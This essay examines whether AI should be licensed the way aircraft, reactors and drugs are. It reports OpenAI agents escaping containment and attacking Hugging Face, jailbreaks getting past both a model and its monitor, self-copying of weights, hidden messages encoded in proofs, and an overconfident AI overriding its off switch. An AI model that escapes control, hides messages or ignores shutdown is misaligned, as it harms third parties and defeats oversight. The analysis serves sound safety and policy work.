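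Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the scheme is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised the testing framework in August but not published it. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

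Yet on 12 June, ten days after the June order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Siddiqui, 2026, *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*). Officials were concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards and use them to search software for flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too.

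The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day.

The episode shows that the US government can already stop a model within hours if it decides that national security is at stake. It also supports the argument of people who distrust officials with this power. Anthropic said it had received little written explanation, and it could not have checked beforehand whether its model complied, because the government had published no standard. Russell's rule would be stricter but more predictable, since developers would know the limits in advance.

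### Two proposals for blocking a model

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would make large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. They would also have to register before developing or operating an advanced model, but registration would require only facts such as the company's address, owners and contacts, not a safety check.

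The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation with a government licence. Its staff would have access to the developer's internal records and report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including the risk from models used only internally. Under the bill, a level is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By this test, a model worth $100 billion a year could have a 5% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $50 billion. Russell wants a fixed limit for each kind of harm, which would apply however useful the model was.

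If the evaluators found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) compares the two in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

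| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the government must show | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for the first 45 days | A detailed case that the model is dangerous, which the court judges "without deference" to the department or the evaluators |
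| How the developer can respond | An expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and then a court | It argues its case in court before or after the judge acts |
| Who may evaluate models | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that certify themselves |
| State laws on catastrophic AI risk | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Does the same, and also stops state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on these grounds |

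Whether officials can act before a dispute is settled matters most when the harm can't be undone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a developer from publishing a model's parameters and argue about it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to persuade a judge, and thousands of people might download the model in the meantime. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

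*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace is dangerous, but thinks the power to halt a model needs a guard against abuse. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with advanced AI might be permanent. He would let the government take a model down first, as it did with Fable 5, but through a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge.

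Anthropic had good reason to worry about arbitrary orders after what happened to it in June. But the FRONTIER Act already limits the Secretary's power. A preliminary order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. These limits address most of Cimino's concern without leaving a dangerous model available during legal disputes.

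Another weakness of Anthropic's draft is that it lets evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim does credit it with good provisions on company security and with addressing containment failures and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the section on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

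Neither bill would have given the government a clear power to stop July's break-in. The break-in killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, although officials might have argued that the agents could have done worse. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control within 72 hours of learning about it. In August the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

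Both bills also differ from Russell's proposal on the main point, because they would let a developer release a model without anyone's approval and would require the government to show that the model was dangerous before stopping it.

### California's lawsuit and shutdown proposal

Without waiting for Congress, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. It appears to be the first such case by an American state. Bonta alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state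 investigations.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That may well be true, since other companies have reported agents escaping their test environments. But OpenAI's response does not address the allegation that it misled people about how often this happened.

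The case relies on older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would total about $270,000 if each undisclosed incident counted as one violation, but could reach billions if the court counted every customer whom a false statement reached. An order to change its testing might matter more to OpenAI than a penalty of either size.

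Unlike a rule about release, a lawsuit can cover what a company does during testing. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide. Two days after Bonta filed the case, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on self-improving AI, according to Way Into AI. None of these proposals is law yet. The shutdown power would let California stop an AI system much as a health inspector can close a restaurant, but it would not require a permit before release, as restaurants need before they open. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, that law might override at least the new standards.

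### The rule closest to Russell's

Of the rules in force, China's are the closest in form to what Russell proposes. A company must provide evidence that its service meets a stated standard and wait for the regulator's approval before offering it to the public. But the standard is mostly about what a chatbot says, so the rules are much further from his proposal in substance. The EU AI Act covers more of the dangers Russell worries about, but it lets developers decide whether their models are safe enough to release.

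The closest proposal to Russell's rule in the United States is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The tests would estimate the likelihood of dangerous incidents, and some would be classified, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Congress has not passed the bill. It would require testing but not a passing result, so it would match Russell's rule only if lawmakers added a limit that systems had to meet before release.

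## Whether the comparison with nuclear power and aviation holds

Aircraft makers have worked to numerical limits on risk for decades, and reactor builders for almost as long. Russell argues that AI developers should do the same. The regulators' documents support him on the burden of proof, which lies with the developer in both industries. But those documents treat the numbers as guidelines, and regulators licensed the first reactors before anyone could calculate such a number.

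### How an airliner gets its certificate

Before a new model of airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA. The two agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then supplies analyses and the results of laboratory, ground and flight tests, and the FAA decides whether they are enough.

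The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to assess equipment such as flight controls and electronics. Engineers list each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked at the wrong moment. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

| Failure | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
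| Major | Much less margin for safety, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. British officials chose it for Concorde. They wanted system failures to cause less than one catastrophe in ten million flight hours, but analysing every hazard together was impractical. They therefore assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and allowed each a hundredth of the total risk. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982.

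The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of catastrophe before it certifies an aircraft. With rare exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also rejects a calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen anyway.

### How engineers calculate one in a billion

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen to cause the accident, and add the probabilities of failures that could each cause it alone.

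Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, any one of which can move the controls, and each fails once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers can measure such a rate by running ten units for six weeks, which would give about 10,000 hours of operation and about ten failures. The table shows the chance of losing all three systems in an hour, first if they fail independently and then if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three.

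| Event in one flight hour | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One particular system fails | Measured | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three fail independently | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| One event disables all three | 1/1,000 × 1/100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The aircraft loses all hydraulic power | Sum of the independent and shared failures | About 1 in 100,000 |

The shared cause makes the accident 10,000 times as likely, even though each part is as reliable as before. Real aircraft can also fail from a shared cause. In 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew used the engines to steer to the runway at Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

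The FAA therefore requires a manufacturer to show that failures are independent before multiplying their probabilities. Otherwise, they count as a single failure. Leaking fluid, a local fire, a shared sensor or a design mistake can each defeat a backup.

In one of the FAA's worked examples, a design meets the one-in-a-billion target but still doesn't comply with the rules. The catastrophe requires two faults. One has a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring during a flight of two and a half hours. The other is hidden, and because mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already there is 1 in 250. Multiplying the two gives exactly one in a billion. But the rules allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault like this, because an aircraft that has one is a single failure away from disaster.

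### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below *p* per hour, a tester needs about 3/*p* hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The world's airlines fly very roughly 80 million hours a year, so they would need almost 40 years to fly that many hours.

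Russell seems to have exaggerated how much testing aviation requires. According to Stellar Moments, he said in January that an aircraft engine must run continuously for 80,000 hours (more than nine years) without failure to be certified. US rules for jet engines require an endurance test of at least 150 hours, along with other tests such as firing birds into the engine. Even 80,000 hours without a failure would show only that an engine fails less often than about once every 27,000 hours.

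He may have been thinking of the reliability of engines already in service. A type of twin-engined airliner can generally fly up to three hours from the nearest airport only if it averages no more than one engine shutdown in about 50,000 engine hours. US regulators allowed up to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, as evidence from service accumulated. This is closer to the staged release that AI companies favour than to proving everything in advance.

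Software is harder to assess than engines because it doesn't wear out. A bug is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right input arrives. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined three ways to show that a program is reliable enough for an aircraft:

- **Testing the finished program.** They used a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing once. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years.
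- **Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement.** In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If it had kept improving at that pace, it would have met the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug would have taken hundreds of thousands of years.
- **Having separate teams write three versions and letting them vote.** Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. If they fail independently, two will be wrong together about once in 93 million hours. If all three always fail on the same inputs, voting does not help, and the system fails about once in 278 hours.

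John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have, presumably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. More testing can't rule out shared failures at the level of reliability aircraft need. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it.

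They concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability or give up measuring it by experiment. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly found that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and relies on what it calls development assurance instead of measured failure rates. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that the list is complete and verify that the design meets it, with more effort where a failure would be worse. For the most critical software, they trace the code back to written requirements. Passengers therefore depend on programs whose failure rate, like that of AI, nobody has measured. But the engineers can explain what each part of an aircraft's program is for, which AI developers cannot do for their systems.

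### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, so Russell is wrong that Boeing bypassed certification. But the FAA relied on a faulty analysis.

Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. As a result of that rating, the rule against single failures did not apply. Yet in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing later made the software about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible did not know about the change.

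After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash, in March 2019. So an approval system also needs a regulator willing to withdraw approval.

The method still relies on assumptions about how pilots will respond, a weakness that Boeing's analysis exposed. The FAA says nobody can yet calculate the probability of a pilot's error, and it lets analysts assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. After the crashes, Congress told the agency to emphasise documenting clearly how quickly pilots respond. Safety arguments for AI also rely on people. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a suspicious run unless they can clear it within 30 minutes works only if staff can tell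 a false alarm from a real one, even when they are tired at night.

Russell blames deregulation for Boeing's losses to Airbus, but it was only part of the cause. Airlines were already ordering large numbers of a more efficient Airbus in 2011, and Boeing launched the 737 MAX in response. The MAX's later crashes made Boeing's position much worse.

### How reactors get a licence

In the United States, a company that wants to build or run a reactor submits a detailed safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff review it, an independent committee of experts advises on the hazards, and opponents can ask for a hearing. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the phrase.

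At first, nuclear regulators had no way to calculate how likely an accident was. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, they instead imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about the consequences, and required several layers of protection, including a strong containment building and distance from towns. A method for calculating the risk arrived only in 1975, when more than 50 American power reactors were already running.

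The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an event such as a power cut and follow every combination of safety systems that work or fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case in ten. This sequence would damage the reactor's core once in 200,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of. As with aircraft, the calculation can be badly wrong if one cause disables several systems at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators.

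The NRC's main benchmark is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If each of the 94 reactors in the United States just met it, the country could expect such an accident about once a century. The agency also wants a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate to happen less than once per 100,000 reactor-years. A 1986 policy proposed a limit of one per million reactor-years for all large releases. The staff then spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993.

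A company gets a licence by meeting the NRC's engineering rules, not these figures. In 1990 the NRC decided that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, so it uses the figures mainly to judge whether its rules are strict enough. Russell's proposal would require the developer to show that a risk is below a legal limit, so it is stricter in form than US nuclear regulation.

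The world's power reactors have had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. That is roughly one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, somewhat worse than the American benchmark. However, three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and two of them happened under other countries' rules.

The NRC is now trying to license reactors faster, under an executive order of May 2025. Sonal Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules in July 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule that limits the NRC's independent advisory committee to new designs and the most important safety questions. Another new rule, which the NRC expects to make its reviews more efficient,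 lets companies use evidence from demonstration reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have authorised.

The rule on demonstration reactors keeps the burden of proof on the applicant. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still show that they meet the requirements and must identify every difference from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety. An equivalent rule would be hard for AI companies to follow, because they release new models every few months and cannot say exactly how training has changed them. But GPT-6.1 Astra shows why such a rule might be needed. It behaved worse than the model it updated, which OpenAI had judged safe enough to release.

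### Whether Chernobyl stopped nuclear power

Russell overstated the effect of Chernobyl when he told Suri that it ended the growth of the nuclear industry. The number of reactors on which construction began each year peaked in 1976, ten years before the accident. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs and interest rates had risen sharply.

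Chernobyl had more influence in parts of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed its last reactor in 1990. Still, the world's nuclear output grew by more than half in the 20 years after the accident, mostly because companies finished plants they had already started.

The history also gives Russell's opponents an argument, because safety rules were one reason for the rising costs. When a utility cancelled a reactor and burned coal instead, people died from the pollution. In 1980 the NRC's expert committee cited an estimate that a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, which a large modern reactor generates in about 15 months. The committee's goal for a nuclear plant was fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output. If a rule blocked a reactor that met this goal and coal replaced it, more people would have died.

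Chernobyl supports Russell's case for independent approval, because an independent regulator that could refuse a licence would have had good reason to reject the Soviet design. The reactor could surge in power when operators tried to shut it down, a flaw that the authorities knew about but had not properly explained to the operators. It also lacked a Western-style containment building. At Three Mile Island, such a building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside even though about half the core melted.

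### What AI developers cannot calculate

An engineer can test a pump alone and expect it to behave much the same way in a power station. A neural network has no parts that can be tested this way. The effect of a single parameter depends on billions of others, so there are no failure rates for individual parts to put into a fault tree.

The safeguards around a model are separate parts, however, and developers can measure how often each one fails. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking. Suppose a monitor missed one in ten of the harmful answers. If the two safeguards failed independently, 0.85% of the attempts would succeed. But a request that tricks the model may well trick the monitor too, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. In the worst case, the monitor would miss all of these answers and 8.5% of the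 attempts would still succeed. A developer who wants credit for several safeguards should have to show that they fail on different requests, as an aircraft maker does with its backups.

Attackers create a different problem, because fault trees assume failures happen at random. If one prompt in a billion makes a model explain how to build a weapon, an ordinary user will almost never come across it. But once an attacker finds the prompt, it may work every time, and anyone can share it. The Go system KataGo beat practically every human opponent but lost consistently to a program trained to exploit it. The NRC's advisers long ago named sabotage as one reason nobody could show with great confidence that a nuclear meltdown was much less likely than once in 10,000 years.

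Copies of a model also share every flaw. Aircraft of the same type share design flaws too, which is why regulators grounded the whole MAX fleet, but their parts wear out at different times. Copies of an AI can also spread a fault to one another. In the July break-in, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack although the company had isolated each one. Using another company's model as a backup would probably help less than one might hope, since the attack on KataGo also won some games against systems it had never trained on. On the other hand, a company can replace a faulty model on its own servers within days, whereas the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

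The aviation method also starts with a list of what the aircraft does. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, so nobody can divide a total risk among 100 known dangers as the British did for Concorde. The FAA faces a smaller version of this problem with emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment. Evacuations vary so much that it cannot estimate how likely a failure is in each, so it accepts specific design features or reliability tests instead of a probability. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by requiring features such as constant monitoring and a tested way to shut a model down.

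The amount of testing is less of an obstacle for AI than for aircraft. A company that ran a million copies of a model at once could complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. But the tests would provide little evidence of safety unless the inputs resembled real use and somebody could recognise a bad answer. If another model marked the answers and always failed to detect one kind of harm, more tests would not reveal that harm.

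### Whether developers should change the design

Russell would say that all these difficulties are reasons to build AI differently. He argued in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that if AI consisted of the separate, understandable parts he favours, engineers could analyse the whole as they do a power station or an aeroplane.

Engineers of aircraft computers reached a similar conclusion decades ago. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that mathematical checking is practical only if the designers plan for it from the start. Reliability can likewise be calculated only if the computer has few interacting parts and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A designer who wants to show that a computer is safe may therefore have to give up some performance. Language models are an extreme case of choosing performance over a design that makes safety easier to show.

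This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI deserves an exemption because nobody can analyse it. It is less useful to a regulator deciding what to do now, because no system of this kind can yet compete with a language model. Aircraft designers could make a computer easier to check by giving up a little speed or convenience, but AI developers might have to give up most of what their customers pay for to do the same.

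They could instead keep the neural network and limit what it can do. For example, a model could suggest experiments while a short conventional program controlled the laboratory equipment and blocked any step outside set limits. Engineers could analyse the short program thoroughly without understanding the model. This works when a simple rule is enough to identify a dangerous action, but it would not stop a chatbot from persuading someone to do something harmful.

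Early nuclear regulators may offer the most useful precedent. They could not calculate how likely a meltdown was, so they assumed that one would happen and asked whether the building would contain it. An AI regulator could assume that a model will try to escape and ask whether the developer's computers would contain it. The July break-in suggests that OpenAI's computers would have failed that test at the time. The test would also have to be harder than the nuclear one, because a model, unlike molten fuel, could search for weaknesses in its containment.

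### Whether medicines are a closer comparison

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol since the 1950s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how it relieves pain. Regulators rely on trials instead of an explanation of how the drug works. The same approach would suit AI developers, who can observe what a model does far better than they can explain why it does it.

Drug regulation also provides one of the best examples of the rule Russell wants. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, did not know that it harmed unborn children, but she repeatedly refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. If Kelsey had needed to prove that the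 drug was dangerous, the company could have sold it for many months before she had the evidence.

A new medicine usually goes through tests on animals, a small trial to find a safe dose, a trial in a few hundred patients and then larger trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Even with 3,000 patients, these trials will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, and harms that develop slowly may appear only after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months.

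AI companies could run trials of this kind for harms to their users. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a mental health crisis during a year, and regulators want to know whether a more flattering chatbot doubles that rate. A trial with about 23,500 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is expensive for a drug company but easy for a business with hundreds of millions of users. It would also provide much better evidence than the messages Russell receives from people who think their chatbot is conscious.

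The comparison is much weaker for the largest dangers. A dangerous medicine mainly harms the people who take it, and its maker can stop a trial that goes badly, but an AI agent can harm people who never agreed to take part, as happened to Hugging Face. No trial could show that a system met Russell's limit on the risk of extinction, and a trial that detected the danger might cause the disaster. Regulators could therefore reasonably ask a company for trials before it releases a chatbot, and for evidence that a model will be contained before it trains or tests one that might help someone cause an epidemic or might escape human control.

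## Whether anyone can prove that an AI system is safe

The strongest evidence that a model will stay contained, or will never cross a red line, would be a mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Russell, describe what such a proof would need. They want developers of the most dangerous systems to give a numerical safety guarantee, and they argue that tests alone can't provide one. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and failures became rare only once engineers had a better theory.

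### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes the effects that people will accept. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The result can be a proof that a harm never happens or an upper limit on its probability.

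Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Weakest version | Middling version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A model of causes and effects that experts have checked in full | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of everything people want |
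| Verifier | No number at all | An automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read |

They don't expect developers to reach the last column everywhere. The maker of a self-driving car might model the car's sensors very rigorously and pedestrians much more loosely. But they think a strong guarantee needs a verifier near the top of the scale, well above the standard tests and automated searches that AI companies mostly rely on now.

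### Trying to prove one red line

Russell's red line against an AI copying itself without permission would apply, for example, to a trillion-parameter model that a company runs as a coding agent on its own servers.

A specification that only prohibits computers outside an approved list from holding the model's parameters would be too narrow, because the agent could send out a compressed version, put half the parameters on each of two machines, or train a new model to imitate the original. A rule against revealing anything about the parameters would be too broad, since every answer the agent gives reveals a little about them. Whoever writes the specification has to choose a limit between these two, and they can't derive that limit mathematically.

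The world model has to include every route by which the parameters could leave, including cables, software and staff. Engineers can describe what each instruction on a processor does, but not a flaw that nobody has found, and GPT-6 Astra found and used two such flaws during a single test. People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the proof to hold for everything a person might do, rather than predicting what the person will do. But no proof is possible if an administrator might carry a disk out of the building. If the model assumes that this can't happen, the guarantee no longer covers an AI that persuades the administrator to do it.

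The verifier would then have to show that no series of inputs leads the network to get its parameters off the servers. Nobody can do this for a network of that size. However, the verifier does not have to analyse the network if something simpler controls its outputs. Suppose the parameters take up one terabyte, and a small separate program counts every byte that leaves the servers and cuts the connection at ten gigabytes, or 1% of the total. Engineers could prove that the counter works whatever the network does, provided that the hardware matches its description. This would show that the model cannot send its full set of parameters through that connection, but not that a heavily compressed copy would be useless or that there is no other way out.

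So a developer could prove something useful about self-copying today, but it would be a good deal less than the red line Russell wants.

### Proofs that travel with software

Russell's proposed chips would rely on proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It works in four steps:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a policy, for example that a program must never touch memory outside its own area.
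2. A programmer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program what would have to be true for it to obey, and checks that the proof establishes this.
4. If the check succeeds, the computer runs the program.

The owner doesn't have to trust the programmer. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still matches, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. A computer can check a proof mechanically, even though finding one may take years. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be just a few hundred lines long, so people can read all of it without understanding the proofs it checks.

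Russell suggests that if more general systems proved too dangerous, people could keep using a formal oracle, which applies the same idea to an AI's output. The AI chooses each step in a proof, and a separate checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A bad choice wastes time but can't produce a false theorem. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* Russell thought such systems would be "reasonably easy to prove safe". Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version that would act only by adding facts to a library. It would train only on mathematics and computer science, so it would learn very little about people.

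AI is now good enough at mathematics for an oracle to be useful. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, a general-purpose model rather than an oracle, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof involved 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results.

Russell also said that an oracle can't lie or manipulate anyone, which is slightly too strong. If a proof has 100 places where either of two steps would work, the oracle's choices could encode a hidden message of 100 bits, enough for about 12 letters. People could prevent this by discarding the proof and keeping only the checker's verdict, though they would learn less. The checker would also pass statements that are true but dangerous, such as a correct calculation of how to make a virus spread faster.

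### Why an uncertain AI would accept an off switch

All of these methods restrain an AI from outside. Russell's assistance games are meant to give the AI its own reason to accept control. In such a game, the person and the AI both do better when the person's preferences are satisfied, but only the person knows those preferences, so the AI has to learn them from what the person says and does.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out what this implies for an off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose an AI is thinking of reorganising its owner's files. It believes there is a 70% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. It has three options:

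- If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the change and leaves the switch alone, an owner who never makes mistakes allows the good change and stops the bad one. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Leaving the switch alone is the best option because the owner's decision removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. The AI estimates that disabling the switch would lower its score by 3 points. The same reasoning works for any other values, as long as the AI is unsure whether the action is good and the owner always decides correctly.

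Real people make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, some good actions are blocked and some bad ones allowed. The expected value of deferring is then 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e*, or 7 − 10*e*, which beats going ahead only if *e* is below 0.3. More generally, if the AI thinks the action is good with probability *p*, deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and going ahead is worth 10(2*p* − 1). The AI should therefore defer whenever *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning whenever it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than it would be by going ahead.

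The AI's willingness to defer therefore fades as it learns.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Error rate at which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

If an AI really is right 999 times in 1,000 and its owner errs once in 100, it would serve the owner better on average by ignoring them. The danger is unjustified confidence. Suppose the owner errs 5% of the time, and the AI is 99% sure that an action is good when the action in fact has an even chance of being bad. The AI calculates an expected value of 9.8 for going ahead and 9.4 for deferring, so it goes ahead. The true expected values are 0 for going ahead and 4.5 for deferring.

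Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). I think it is the most serious one, because people most need an off switch when the AI has misunderstood what they want, and the mathematical guarantee no longer holds in that case.

More data does not necessarily correct an AI's misunderstanding of what people want. Someone who buys cigarettes every day might enjoy smoking or be desperate to quit. If they want to quit, an AI that assumes people always buy what they want will grow more certain of the wrong answer with each purchase. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data don't settle what someone prefers, and that methods for learning preferences are highly sensitive to assumptions about how people behave. Russell adds that preferences change, so an AI might satisfy people by manipulating what they want.

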